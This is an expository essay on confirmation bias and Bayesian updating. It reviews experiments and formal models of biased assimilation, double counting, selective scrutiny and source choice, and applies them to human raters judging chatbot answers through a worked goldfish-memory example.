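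Skeptics and parapsychologists both gave higher ratings to studies whose results fitted their beliefs. The effect was stronger among the skeptics, which MacCoun finds intriguing, but Ersby reports that this difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10), so it is weak evidence that the groups differed. In their written comments, the skeptics were less critical of the well-designed study than of the badly designed one, whereas the parapsychologists criticized both equally.

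Whether Koehler's argument justifies the ratings depends on what the scientists were rating. A skeptic who reads about a positive ganzfeld result may reasonably suspect that information leaked between the rooms in some way the report doesn't mention. But if the report says the judges were blind, a positive result does not make blind judging a worse method. The result can reasonably change how much a reader trusts the study as a whole, but it should not change how they rate a procedure the report describes. MacCoun makes the related point that Bayesian defences in general work if people estimate the strength of the evidence soundly before combining it with their priors, but much of the research suggests that this estimate is biased.

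Something other than reliability also seems to affect such ratings. Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, asked 94 participants to state a belief about a study's outcome before they read the research report. Participants whose belief the study confirmed rated its methods more highly and found the results more obvious, important and interesting. Agreement with a prior belief is a reason to trust a study, but that hardly explains why these participants also found the results more interesting.

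Surveys of trust in the media are even harder to interpret. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite one in which nearly 30% of conservatives, but fewer than 15% of liberals, said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported. For National Public Radio, the figures were under 20% for conservatives and over 35% for liberals. Gentzkow and Shapiro claim only that this evidence fits two explanations: readers may infer an outlet's quality from how well its reports match their beliefs, or they may simply like to hear their own views.

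### Experiments on speakers and their claims

Collins and colleagues tested whether a single claim changes people's opinion of the speaker. In one scenario, Michael, described as either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, recommends a remedy for a severe cough. Some participants read that he suggested plenty to drink, others that he suggested Valium. They rated his reliability from 0 to 10 before and after learning what he had said.

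Among 131 people, recruited largely through Lund University, expected claims raised the speaker's rating by an average of 0.45 points and unexpected claims lowered it by 1.12. When the experiment was repeated with 79 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, expected claims again raised the rating, by 0.51 points, but unexpected claims lowered it by only 0.20, too little to distinguish from no effect. The unexpected claims may not have surprised the second group enough. In companion experiments, people from the first pool initially rated how convincing these claims were at 2.96 out of 10, while Mechanical Turk workers rated them 4.31, and a claim near the middle of the scale should barely affect trust.

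The companion experiments tested the reverse effect, that of a speaker's reliability on how convincing a claim seems. Participants found a claim more convincing after learning that it came from a reliable speaker (by 1.84 points in one experiment and 2.23 in the other), and less convincing if the speaker was unreliable (by 0.72 and 1.73). Collins and colleagues take the decreases as support for Olsson's model, because under Bovens and Hartmann's model an unreliable speaker should have no effect. However, participants first saw each claim without a speaker, and they may have assumed that it came from a respectable source. Learning that it came from an unreliable speaker, such as a drug addict, would then lower the rating even if they thought his word was uninformative rather than misleading.

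In a final experiment, with 416 people, the researchers never mentioned reliability. Participants imagined that they overheard Michael give his advice about coughs, and that he later told them a new medicine called Fluentem can prevent heart attacks and strokes. The researchers had chosen this second claim to be neither likely nor unlikely. Participants found such neutral claims 0.64 points more convincing on a scale from 0 to 10 if the speaker's earlier claim had been expected than if it had been unexpected (95% interval 0.24 to 1.05).

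Most of this difference seems to have come from unexpected claims lowering the ratings. People who heard no earlier claim gave ratings 0.56 points higher than those who had heard an unexpected one, but only 0.09 points lower than those who had heard an expected one. Neither comparison was conclusive by the researchers' criterion, but the pattern fits the formula's prediction that disagreement lowers trust in a source more than agreement raises it.

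### Claims the rater cannot check

A rater judging a long chatbot answer is in a similar position, because the answer mixes claims they have an opinion about with claims they know nothing about. Suppose the two goldfish answers also recommend different water temperatures, and the rater has no idea which of the two is right. The rater is 80% sure that goldfish have a three-second memory, and thinks each answer's author is equally likely to know the subject or to be guessing throughout. By Bayes' rule, the rater should be 70% confident that the answer affirming the three-second memory also has the right temperature. Even if a developer asked only which answer gave better advice about water, the rater's belief in the memory myth would still affect an honest label.

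The effect grows when a single answer makes several claims on which the rater already has an opinion. The author again either knows the subject or guesses, and the rater starts by considering these equally likely. If the answer agrees with five separate beliefs that the rater holds with 70% confidence, the probability that the author is knowledgeable rises from 50% to 84%. If it contradicts all five, the probability falls to 7%. The rater should then believe a further claim in the answer, on which they had no opinion, with 92% confidence in the first case and 54% in the second.

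These numbers are large because the poor author is assumed to know nothing. If poor authors are right 80% of the time, confidence in the further claim is 91% when the answer agrees with one belief held at 70%, and only falls to 89% when it disagrees. Trust should also spread from one claim to another only if mistakes tend to occur together, so that an answer that is wrong about memory is more likely to be wrong about water. It is less obvious that mistakes cluster this way in two answers from the same chatbot than in answers from two people, one of whom may keep fish and know more about them. The speakers in Collins and colleagues' experiments were human, so the results do not show how far raters generalize from one claim to another within a chatbot's answer.

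Looking up one familiar claim can change how much the rater trusts the rest of the answer. If the goldfish rater found out that the three-second memory is a myth, they should switch from 70% confidence in the affirming answer's water temperature to 83% confidence in the other answer's, even though they have learned nothing new about water temperature itself.

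## When the same belief is counted twice

A judge can reasonably think less of an answer because it contradicts something they believe. But it is a mistake to then treat the answer's apparent weakness as a further reason to hold the belief. That counts the belief twice, because the belief is what made the answer seem weaker.

### The death-penalty experiment

The best-known demonstration comes from Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and selected 48 with strong, consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. For each study, students first saw only the result and rated how far the study had changed their views, from −8 to 8. They then read a description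 of the methods, with criticisms and replies, and gave that rating again, along with a rating of how well the researchers had carried out the study.

Guess and Coppock (2020) reprint the averages. A positive change is a shift towards capital punishment.

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
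| Change after result only, deterrence study | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Change after result only, no-deterrence study | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Change after details, deterrence study | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Change after details, no-deterrence study | +0.7 | −0.8 |

When the students knew only the results, both groups shifted their views towards the evidence. After reading the details, each group reported that both studies had moved it towards the view it already held.

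Lord and colleagues thought the students' "sin" was using "evidence already processed in a biased manner" to strengthen the beliefs that had caused the bias, rather than the biased grading itself. A supporter of the death penalty who finds the no-deterrence study weak can reasonably give it little or no weight. But a weak study against the death penalty is not evidence for it, unless the researchers who ran the study are wrong more often than they are right.

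The quality ratings have replicated better than the polarization. Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online with 118 people and got very similar results. But they object that the original study had no control condition and asked people to report how their own views had changed. No replication that instead compared opinions before and after the experiment has found polarization. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence, supporters and opponents both moved towards the side the evidence favoured. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that mixed evidence occasionally makes moderate views more extreme.

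Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, consider a 1983 experiment by Darley and Gross more direct evidence because the experimenters created the beliefs themselves. Seventy undergraduates estimated the reading level of a nine-year-old girl. Some saw her playing in a poor neighbourhood and others in a prosperous one. Their average estimates were grade 3.90 and grade 4.29, respectively. Half of each group also watched the same video of her answering questions, with mixed success. Their estimates averaged 3.71 and 4.67, so the gap was more than twice as large among students who had seen this identical evidence.

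### A verdict mistaken for evidence

Rabin and Schrag give the example of a teacher marking an unclear exam answer. The teacher may reasonably use what they know about the pupil to interpret it. If two pupils write similar answers, the one with the better record may get the better grade. But the teacher can't then cite the two grades as further evidence that this pupil is more able.

A rater can make the same mistake with their own verdicts. Let L be the log-odds of the rater's belief before a new check, and d the log-likelihood ratio from that check. The correct updated belief is L + d, which is also the rater's verdict on which answer is more likely to be right. If the rater forgets that the verdict already includes L and adds it to L as new evidence, the result is 2L + d.

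The rater in the table starts out 80% sure of the goldfish myth, so L starts at 1.39. The rater then makes three independent checks. Each is 70% reliable and goes against the myth, so d is −0.85 every time.

| | Belief counted once | Belief counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.39 (80%) | 1.39 (80%) |
| After one adverse check | 0.54 (63%) | 1.93 (87%) |
| After two | −0.31 (42%) | 3.00 (95%) |
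| After three | −1.16 (24%) | 5.16 (99.4%) |

Under full double counting, adverse evidence strengthens a belief whenever it is too weak to overturn it. A smaller double count produces ordinary biased assimilation, where adverse evidence weakens the belief, but by less than it should. If the rater counts only a fifth of the belief again, the first adverse check lowers their confidence from 80% to 69%, when it should fall to 63%.

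Rabin and Schrag also quote a story from the philosopher Karl Popper, who in 1919 described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler. Adler immediately explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings, though he had not seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that with this new case, his experience was presumably thousand-and-one-fold. He suspected that Adler had also interpreted each earlier case by the theory and then counted it as confirmation.

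### Discounted and misread evidence

Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, put Bayesian and biased learning into one formal model. As Pilgrim and colleagues describe it, a politician's supporters multiply any evidence that the politician is corrupt by a factor α, less than 1, before they update.

On the log-odds scale, the goldfish rater would move up by 0.85 after a favourable check but down by only α × 0.85 after an adverse one. If the claim is false and the check is right 70% of the time, the average change per check is

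0.85 × (0.3 − 0.7α)

This is positive if α is less than 3/7, so a rater who gives adverse checks less than about 43% of their proper weight grows more confident in the false claim, on average, the more they check it. At half the proper weight, checking still corrects the error, but eight times as slowly as it would at full weight.

*Mathematical models of confirmation bias* (Baker, 2022) shows that similar discounting can leave a lasting error when people estimate a quantity. Suppose someone's blood pressure readings average 140 with a standard deviation of 10, and they distrust the high ones. If the distrust is mild, Baker's formula puts their eventual estimate at 138. Further readings make the person more certain without correcting the error.

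Gerber and Green did not think researchers had established such discounting. In *Beyond the Running Tally*, Bartels (2002) quotes their conclusion that most studies said to show biased learning are either inconclusive or consistent with Bayes' rule. One reason is that people who rate a study as poor may still update on it.

In Rabin and Schrag's model, people misread adverse evidence instead of discounting it. A judge starts undecided between two hypotheses and receives a series of independent signals, each right with probability q. Once the judge leans to one side, they misread each adverse signal as favourable with probability m, and do not know that they do this. Otherwise they follow Bayes' rule perfectly. (Rabin and Schrag write θ for q and q for m.)

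If the judge leans towards the false hypothesis, a signal appears to support it either because the signal is wrong or because the judge misreads a correct one. The probability of this is (1 − q) + mq, which exceeds one half when

m > 1 − 1/(2q)

When signals are right 70% of the time, a judge who has picked the wrong side and misreads more than 29% of the signals against it will see more apparent support than opposition, and may never change their mind. If signals are right 75% of the time and the judge misreads half of those against their belief, they have a 13% chance of ending up certain of the false hypothesis, even after unlimited evidence. The chance is 48% if they start out 75% sure of it, whereas a judge who never misread a signal would always reach the truth.

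The model also implies that evidence such a judge reports against their own view is worth more than evidence they report in its favour. Suppose signals are right 75% of the time, the judge misreads 95% of those that go against their view, and they have counted four signals for a hypothesis and three against. The judge puts the odds at 3 to 1 in favour. Someone who knew about the misreading would put them at 0.63 to 1, because the three signals against are probably genuine and most of the four in favour may have been misread.

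Rabin and Schrag do not explain why people misread evidence. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, suggest that people sensibly use their current belief to interpret an ambiguous signal, but then remember only the interpretation. In one example, two people see the same sequence of three signals for A, two for B and five ambiguous ones. The first starts out 75% sure of A and the second 75% sure of B. Each remembers all or nearly all of the ambiguous signals as support for their own side, so the first ends up more than 99% sure of A and the second more than 95% sure of B.

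Fryer and colleagues tested this with 608 people, who read summaries of real research on climate change and the death penalty. Participants interpreted the summaries in line with their prior beliefs, but the effect was small. People at opposite ends of the belief scale rated a summary roughly one or two points apart on a scale from −8 to 8. More than half the participants moved further from the average belief on at least one topic, but this is weak evidence of polarization because random changes of mind would often produce the same result.

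### Forgetting why a source seemed reliable

A judge who is also learning whom to trust can count a belief twice without misreading anything. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, simulated people who reason well but do not know how good their evidence is. In the step-by-step method that Pilgrim and colleagues take from this work, a judge holds one belief about the claim and another about the source, updates both after each report, and starts from the updated beliefs when the next report arrives. The final belief then depends on the order of the reports, even though it shouldn't. Hahn and colleagues found that people who misjudge their evidence still reach accurate beliefs under some conditions, and that under others no strategy for estimating the quality of the evidence helps.

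Pilgrim and colleagues build on this in their BIASR model, which stands for Bayesian updating with an Independence Approximation and Source Reliability. Let H be the claim, R the hypothesis that the source is reliable, and D a report. When the report arrives, the judge correctly makes the joint update described in the previous section:

P(H, R | D) = P(D | H, R) × P(H, R) / P(D)

The judge then adds up the combinations of claim and source to get one probability for each, and forgets the rest. When the next report arrives, they treat the two as independent:

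P(H, R) ≈ P(H) × P(R)

But the first report made the judge's trust in the source and their belief in the claim partly depend on each other, and the judge has forgotten this.

Suppose a rater is 80% sure that goldfish have a three-second memory and reads two unfamiliar blogs. The first has three posts supporting the claim, and the second has three contradicting it. As in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulations, each blog has a 50% chance of being reliable. A reliable blog's posts are right 75% of the time, and an unreliable one's are right half the time. The table compares a rater who remembers the link between claim and source with one who forgets it after every post.

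| Post | Belief, link remembered | Trust in this blog, link remembered | Belief, link forgotten | Trust in this blog, link forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| First blog, for | 87% | 57% | 87% | 57% |
| First blog, for | 91% | 65% | 92% | 64% |
| First blog, for | 94% | 73% | 96% | 72% |
| Second blog, against | 90% | 36% | 93% | 35% |
| Second blog, against | 86% | 27% | 91% | 23% |
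| Second blog, against | 80% | 24% | 88% | 15% |

The evidence is evenly balanced, so the rater should finish where they started. The forgetful rater finishes at 88%.

Both raters give the first post from each blog the right weight, but the forgetful rater's error starts with a blog's second post. Just before the last post, the careful rater knows that the second blog is 69% likely to be reliable if the claim is false, but only 20% likely if it is true. The forgetful rater remembers only an overall trust of 23% and uses it in both cases. The last post therefore divides the forgetful rater's odds that the claim is true by 1.27, when it should divide them by 1.50. Their belief in the myth had already lowered their trust in the blog, and that lower trust now makes them give too little weight to the blog's evidence against the myth.

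### How the five forms of bias follow

Biased evaluation is the easiest to see. The forgetful rater ends up with 72% trust in the first blog and 15% in the second. Some of this difference is justified, since the careful rater also trusts the first blog more, by 64% to 24%. But the careful rater lowers their trust in the first blog from 73% to 64% when the second contradicts it, while the forgetful rater has no record that would let them make this revision.

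Biased assimilation appears in the belief itself, which rises too far after the supporting posts and falls too little after the contradicting ones.

Forgetfulness can also polarise attitudes. Suppose a second forgetful reader starts with the same trust in both blogs as the first, but is only 20% sure of the claim. After the same six posts, the second reader is 16% sure, while the first has gone from 80% to 88%. Fully coherent people can polarise too, but only if they also differ in some other belief, such as how far they trust the sources.

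Pilgrim and colleagues define belief perseverance as giving early evidence more influence than equally strong evidence that comes later. A forgetful reader who starts undecided ends up 58% sure of the claim after these posts, but would end up 42% sure if they read the second blog first. Something similar could explain the classic, slightly different case, in which people keep a belief after learning that its only basis was made up. Someone who has forgotten how a belief depended on a source cannot take the belief back when the source turns out to be worthless.

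The fifth form is selective search. Pilgrim and colleagues assume that people choose the source they expect to reduce their uncertainty most. A reader who trusts one blog and thinks the other is mostly guessing will expect to learn more from the first. In the simulations, careful readers slightly prefer the source that agrees with them, but forgetful readers prefer it much more strongly.

### Whether the shortcut is reasonable

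Pilgrim and colleagues defend the shortcut as a sensible way to save memory. To keep track of every combination of 300 yes-or-no beliefs, a person would need about 10^90 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Treating the beliefs as independent would reduce this to 600. Nobody can follow Bayes' rule exactly on the larger scale, so the researchers argue that a fair standard of rationality must allow for approximations.

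The argument shows that people have to forget many links between their beliefs, but not necessarily the link between a claim and its source. Keeping one claim linked to one source takes four numbers, one for each combination, and counted the same way, storing the two beliefs separately also takes four. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that people probably keep some beliefs linked. As evidence that people often lose the link to the source, they cite research in which people remember a belief but are wrong about where it came from.

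They also cite two experiments that compared judging evidence piece by piece with judging it all together. In a study by Carlson, Meloy and Russo, people who read about two restaurants one attribute at a time tended to prefer the one whose best feature came first, but people who saw each restaurant's attributes on a single page did not. In Redlawsk's simulated election, negative information about a favoured candidate raised the candidate's rating among people who judged as they went along, but lowered it among those told to remember the information and prepare to justify their choice. These results fit the model, although Redlawsk's second group may simply have tried harder to be accurate. To reproduce the higher ratings in Redlawsk's first group, Pilgrim and colleagues also had to assume that unreliable sources are wrong more often than right.

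Pilgrim and colleagues explain why a sensible person might make this mistake. But even if the shortcut is the best that a limited memory can do, it errs in a predictable direction, so that person's conclusions should still be corrected. Similarly, a thermometer that always reads two degrees high may be worth owning, but its owner should subtract two degrees from each reading.

Fryer and colleagues' model also shows that interpreting ambiguous evidence by one's current belief, and storing only the interpretation, is close to optimal for someone who must act at once and cares little about learning later. A patient person does better to interpret ambiguous signals at random at first, and to rely on their beliefs only after they have learned more. A rater has to choose an answer now, so relying on current beliefs may suit them, but the developer is left with whatever a model learns from the labels.

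The evidence on how much people depart from Bayes' rule is mixed. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues found that almost two thirds of participants in an experiment on financial advisers made choices consistent with a limited-memory model, in which people interpret unclear signals as confirming what they already think. But Hill, in *Learning Together Slowly*, found that people learning political facts updated about 73% as much as Bayes' rule required, with only a modest bias towards their prior beliefs. Their beliefs did not polarize, and with small payments for accuracy they converged towards the truth. Double counting therefore does not always grow unchecked, as it does in the simplest models, at least when the facts are clear and people are paid to be accurate.

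### A rater with hundreds of answers on one subject

Suppose the goldfish rater spends a week on 200 pairs of answers that disagree about the three-second memory. If the rater's checks are independent and each is 70% reliable, the rater should soon abandon the myth. Twenty checks would on average give 14 results against the myth and 6 for it, enough to lower the rater's confidence in it from 80% to less than 1%.

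In practice, the rater may be checking against the same vague memory of a documentary each time. That memory should count only once, so their confidence should stay at 63% if it contradicts the claim or 90% if it supports it.

But a rater who picks the more likely answer every time will also have recorded 200 verdicts that the affirming answer was better. Like Adler, they may come to treat these verdicts as experience. If each one multiplies the odds by 1.02, their confidence will rise from 80% to 99.5% by the end of the week without their having learned anything.

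The rater is then much harder to correct. A 90% reliable check would have overturned the original belief, but it cannot overturn one held at 99.5%. If the rater chooses in proportion to their posterior, they now prefer the false answer on 99% of pairs, up from 71%. A developer who sees the labels become more consistent might conclude that the rater is gaining expertise.

The studies of double counting involved students, voters and clients of financial advisers, so they do not show how strong the effect is in paid raters. A developer could measure it by showing raters some of the same pairs at the start and end of the week. Raters who learn from independent checks would choose the myth less often the second time, while those who count their own earlier verdicts as evidence would choose it more often.

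## How judges choose what to check

In the basic model, the rater makes one check of fixed reliability, and it bears equally on both answers. In practice, a rater with a few minutes has to choose between looking for mistakes in the answer they disagree with, looking for mistakes in the other one, and finding a source to consult. A rater who weighs every finding correctly can still go wrong if they only looked in one place.

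### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), partly defends people who search unevenly for flaws. He points out that people in experiments like the death-penalty study spend more time on evidence against their views than on evidence they like, and that many of the weaknesses they find in the opposing evidence are real.

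Kelly imagines two versions of Cebes, who hears Socrates argue that humans have immortal souls. Both are convinced that humans don't. The first reasons that an argument for a false conclusion must contain a mistake, and doesn't look for it. Kelly calls this dogmatism. The second also expects a mistake, so he studies the argument closely and discovers that Socrates uses a word in two senses. His disbelief made him look, but he rejects the argument because of the ambiguous word, which would be an equally good reason for someone who believed in immortal souls.

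Dogmatism makes beliefs depend on the order of the evidence. If two equally reliable experts disagree, a dogmatist will believe whichever one they asked first. Kelly makes the same objection to Lord and colleagues' view that people with well-supported beliefs may give contrary studies less credence. A judge who updates belief and trust together, as described earlier, and remembers how the two are linked avoids this problem, because they reach the same conclusion whatever order the evidence comes in.

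Extra scrutiny also produces alternative explanations. Suppose a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than its neighbour without it. A supporter of the death penalty may accept this as a sign of deterrence, while an opponent looks for another cause and notices that the neighbour has a younger population. The figures should then persuade the opponent less. Kelly argues that both people can be reasonable, because how strongly data support a hypothesis depends on which rival explanations a person knows about, and the opponent now knows about one more.

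The 2021 abstract *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* argues that scrutiny is defensible only if the evidence has a real chance of lowering the person's confidence. Someone determined to keep looking until they find a fault is no better than a dogmatist.

### Correcting for a one-sided search

Kelly's defence covers only people who don't know that they search unevenly. Suppose your only source of information about Leopold passes on everything bad about him and withholds everything good. You can reasonably think badly of Leopold until you learn this, but then you should revise your opinion. Kelly concludes that people who know about selective scrutiny should likewise be less confident in beliefs that have probably benefited from it.

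To see what this correction involves, suppose the goldfish rater has time to check the practical advice in only one of the two answers. Half of the answers on each side of the goldfish memory question contain a serious flaw in this advice. A check finds 60% of these flaws and never raises a false alarm. The rater always checks the answer they disagree with, which here is the one that corrects their belief about goldfish memory.

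If both answers are flawed, the rater finds the correction's flaw 60% of the time and never finds the other answer's. A rater who marks answers down only for the flaws they find will rate the correction lower on 60% of these pairs and never higher, even though both answers have the same number of flaws.

A careful rater would remember that the unchecked answer still has a 50% chance of being flawed. After checking the correction and finding nothing wrong, they would also lower their estimate of the chance that it is flawed from 50% to 29%. They should then think its advice is probably the better of the two.

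| | Careful rater's average probability of a flaw: correction / affirming answer | How often a careless rater marks down: correction / affirming answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers flawed | 71% / 50% | 60% / 0% |
| Neither answer flawed | 29% / 50% | 0% / 0% |
| All pairs | 50% / 50% | 30% / 0% |

Even the careful rater is too harsh on the correction when both answers are flawed, but too generous to it when neither is flawed, and the two errors cancel out over many pairs. The careless rater's errors all go in one direction. One-sided checking is therefore harmless on average if the rater draws the right conclusion from finding no flaw.

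### Which answer is worth checking

*Conservative Treatment of Evidence* (Fatollahi, 2022) argues that Kelly's worry is largely unwarranted. Nobody can investigate everything, so people should concentrate on the evidence that would change their beliefs most if it were genuine. When someone already thinks a claim is more likely than not, that is the evidence against the claim. For a goldfish rater who is 80% sure, a favourable result from a 70% reliable check adds 10 percentage points and an adverse one subtracts 17, so it matters more whether the adverse result is sound. If the rater is 99% sure, neither result moves them by more than about 1.3 points, and Fatollahi thinks it can be reasonable not to investigate at all.

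Fatollahi suggests that extra scrutiny of contrary evidence may weaken a person's beliefs in the long run. This could happen if they accept evidence only after investigating it, because contrary evidence would then be the only kind they accept.

When a rater compares two answers that contradict each other, finding an error in either one may settle the question. Suppose a careful check exposes the error in an answer whose main claim is false 60% of the time, and never finds an error in a true answer. The rater is 80% sure the goldfish myth is true.

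| Answer checked | Chance of finding an error | Belief in the myth if an error is found / not found | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 48% | 100% / 62% | 80% |
| Affirming answer | 12% | 0% / 91% | 92% |

Checking the correction never changes the label. If the rater finds an error, they become certain of the myth they already believed, and if they find none, they still think the myth is more likely than not. A failed search would change their mind only if they caught more than 75% of errors. Checking the affirming answer is less likely to reveal an error, but any error it reveals corrects a label.

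The choice is less clear if raters are better at finding errors in answers they disagree with. Suppose they still catch 60% of those errors, but only 20% of errors in answers they agree with. Checking the affirming answer now gives 84% correct labels, which is still better than the 80% from checking the correction. But checking the correction makes the rater's probability more accurate. It reduces the average squared gap between that probability and the truth from 0.160 to 0.123, compared with 0.133 for checking the affirming answer. A rater who wants accurate probabilities might therefore choose differently from one who wants correct labels.

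### When finding nothing is hard to interpret

Kevin Dorst defends uneven scrutiny, even by people who know they are doing it. *Rational Polarization* (Dorst, 2023) starts from the standard Bayesian result that people cannot expect evidence to move their confidence in a particular direction. In the table above, a rater who checks the correction has a 48% chance of ending at 100% confidence and a 52% chance of ending at about 62%, which averages out to the original 80%. Yet people can often predict how their views will shift. Before reading a book praising capitalism and another attacking it, Dorst could guess how each would shift his views.

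Dorst's explanation is that evidence is sometimes ambiguous, meaning that a person cannot be sure how confident it should make them. In the main example, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters and blanks, such as P?A?ET ("planet"), can be completed to make an English word. The experimenter has tossed a fair coin and shows her a solvable puzzle if it landed heads and an unsolvable one if tails. Haley finds the word in half of the solvable puzzles.

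| | Chance | Standard Bayesian confidence in heads | Confidence in Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haley finds a word | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| There is a word, but she misses it | 25% | 33% | 67% |
| There is no word | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Average | | 50% | 58% |

The models differ when Haley misses a word. Dorst assumes that solvable puzzles look slightly more like words, and that Haley should respond to this hint even though she can't be certain she has noticed it. Her confidence is then always at least as accurate as the standard Bayesian's, and sometimes more accurate. But on average it rises from 50% to 58%, because she reacts strongly when there is a word and only a little when there isn't.

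Suppose Haley does this with hundreds of coins. At first she thinks there is an even chance that more than half of them landed heads. By the end, her average confidence in heads has risen to about 58%, so she is almost certain that more than half did. Someone whose puzzles are solvable on tails becomes almost certain that more than half landed tails. Both could have predicted this from the start, even though they expected each puzzle to make them more accurate.

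Dorst tested the basic effect with four coin tosses per person. Average confidence in heads was 57.7% among people whose puzzles were solvable if the coin landed heads, and 36.3% among those whose puzzles were solvable if it landed tails. Other participants saw marbles drawn from urns, evidence that was sometimes weak but always easy to interpret. Their opinions also moved apart, but significantly less.

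Looking for a flaw in an argument is like looking for a word. Someone who finds a flaw knows how to interpret the result, but someone who finds none may wonder whether they missed one. In one of Dorst's examples, a person who is 25% sure that guns increase safety examines a study supporting that claim, and can expect their confidence to fall to 24.2% on average. This average shift is tiny but always in the same direction, so it builds up over many studies.

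Dorst adds that people are better at finding flaws in arguments against their own views, partly because they have learned how to answer such arguments. They can therefore often expect to learn more by examining unwelcome evidence. In simulations, two groups repeatedly chose whichever of two studies they expected to improve their accuracy more. The groups were better at finding flaws in studies on opposite sides, and their opinions diverged.

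### Objections to rational polarization

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the ambiguity disappears once we specify whether Haley notices that the letters look like a word. If she has a prior for every combination of observation and answer, ordinary Bayesian updating applies and she can't predict which way her confidence will move. The post accepts that nobody can keep track of so many probabilities and that the resulting errors may help to explain real polarization, but it treats those errors as failures of rationality.

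This objection is hard to dismiss because, in Dorst's model, Haley should be 67% confident that there is a word only if there is one she missed, and 33% confident only if there is none. If she could tell which confidence was right, she would know whether there was a word. So for the model to work, she must respond correctly to a hint without knowing that she has done so. Dorst thinks this is possible, since someone can be humble without knowing it.

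A trader can't make a guaranteed profit from Haley, although a commenter on the post argues otherwise. The commenter's trader buys a bet on heads now and arranges to buy a bet on tails at the price Haley expects to charge later, but she has no reason to agree to that price in advance. A trader who bought a one-dollar bet on tails at her price after every puzzle would still gain about 8 cents each time on average, because she is miscalibrated, with an average confidence of 58% in heads, which comes up half the time.

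The argument needs a further concession to cover a long sequence of puzzles. If Haley expects to become 90% sure of a claim that she now considers 50% likely, she must also expect to be wrong nearly half the time. Dorst therefore requires each step to improve her accuracy only on the questions she cares about, and lets her forget each puzzle's letters while keeping the confidence they gave her. Like the forgetful raters in the previous section, she keeps a conclusion after losing the details that would have let her question it. Dorst suspects that predictable polarization would be impossible if each step also had to make her more accurate about what she ought to believe.

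Dorst accepts that someone choosing a policy for a whole lifetime would expect to do better by examining both sides equally. A developer who collects thousands of labels is effectively choosing such a policy. Dorst's argument therefore gives the developer no reason to let raters check only the answers they dislike, even if each rater's choice is reasonable at the time.

### Looking where a belief predicts success

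People can also search unevenly for evidence before they have any to examine. In an experiment published by the psychologist Peter Wason in 1960, participants learned that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and tried to discover it by proposing other triples. Many guessed that the numbers had to rise by two and tried examples such as 8, 10, 12. These always fitted, because the actual rule allowed any three rising numbers. Only a triple they expected to fail, such as 1, 2, 3, could have shown them their guess was too narrow.

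Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that these participants were using a "positive test strategy", testing cases where the hypothesis predicts a yes. This isn't the same as avoiding evidence against the hypothesis. The strategy fails in Wason's task because every case that fits the guess also fits the true rule, but it works well when the thing being explained is rare and the guess covers roughly the right number of cases.

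Suppose 100 of 1,000 chatbot answers are wrong, and a rater suspects that the wrong ones are the 100 that cite no source. In fact, only 60 of those are wrong, and the other 40 wrong answers are among the 900 that cite a source. If the rater checks an answer without a source (a positive test), there is a 40% chance that it will be correct and contradict the hypothesis. If they check an answer with a source, the chance of finding a wrong one is 40 in 900, or about 4%. The positive test is therefore about nine times as likely to show that the hypothesis is mistaken.

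A like-minded source can be useful for a similar reason. Suppose an adviser either knows the truth and reports it, or knows nothing and always gives the answer you favour. If this adviser contradicts you, they must know the truth, whereas an adviser who defaults to the opposite answer might contradict you because they know nothing.

An online experiment in 2017 tested whether 201 Americans understood this. Participants guessed the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of mostly blue balls, after choosing one of two experts to consult. When uninformed, the Blue Expert said "blue" and the Red Expert said "red". Participants knew how many balls of each colour there were and how often each expert was uninformed. The table shows the best accuracy possible with each expert and how often participants chose the Blue Expert.

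| Blue balls | Uninformed: Blue Expert / Red Expert | Best accuracy: Blue Expert / Red Expert | Chose Blue Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% / 50% | 80% / 70% | 66% |
| 80% | 50% / 50% | 90% / 80% | 70% |
| 60% | 70% / 30% | 72% / 82% | 24% |
| 80% | 70% / 30% | 86% / 80% | 24% |

When the experts were equally reliable, most participants correctly chose the one who leaned towards the more likely colour. When the Red Expert was more reliable, about three quarters chose that expert, even in the last condition, where it was a mistake. Participants in that condition guessed less accurately than they would have by always guessing blue. Many also failed to guess red after the Blue Expert said "red", even though that report was conclusive.

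The participants seem to have simply asked the more reliable expert, paying little attention to the strength of their prior. They had no stake in the colour and knew exactly how reliable the experts were. Outside the laboratory, people have to estimate reliability, and they may judge it partly by whether a source agrees with them. Choosing the source that seems more reliable could then lead them to like-minded sources even when those are less reliable.

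### A derivation that uses quantum probability

Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026), in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, also derive a preference for like-minded sources from the aim of making fewer errors. A person has to choose between two hypotheses and can consult any source on a continuous scale of bias, much like choosing among newspapers. Each hypothesis and each source has an angle. If hypothesis k is true, a source at angle θ gives a positive report with probability

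cos²((θ − θₖ)/2)

The researchers then find the source that minimizes the chance of picking the wrong hypothesis. Someone with no prior opinion should choose a neutral source. As their confidence in one hypothesis grows, the best choice shifts steadily towards sources that favour it.

If p is the prior for one hypothesis and δ is the angle between the two, the chance of error after n well-chosen reports is

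½ × (1 − √(1 − 4p(1 − p) cos²ⁿ(δ/2)))

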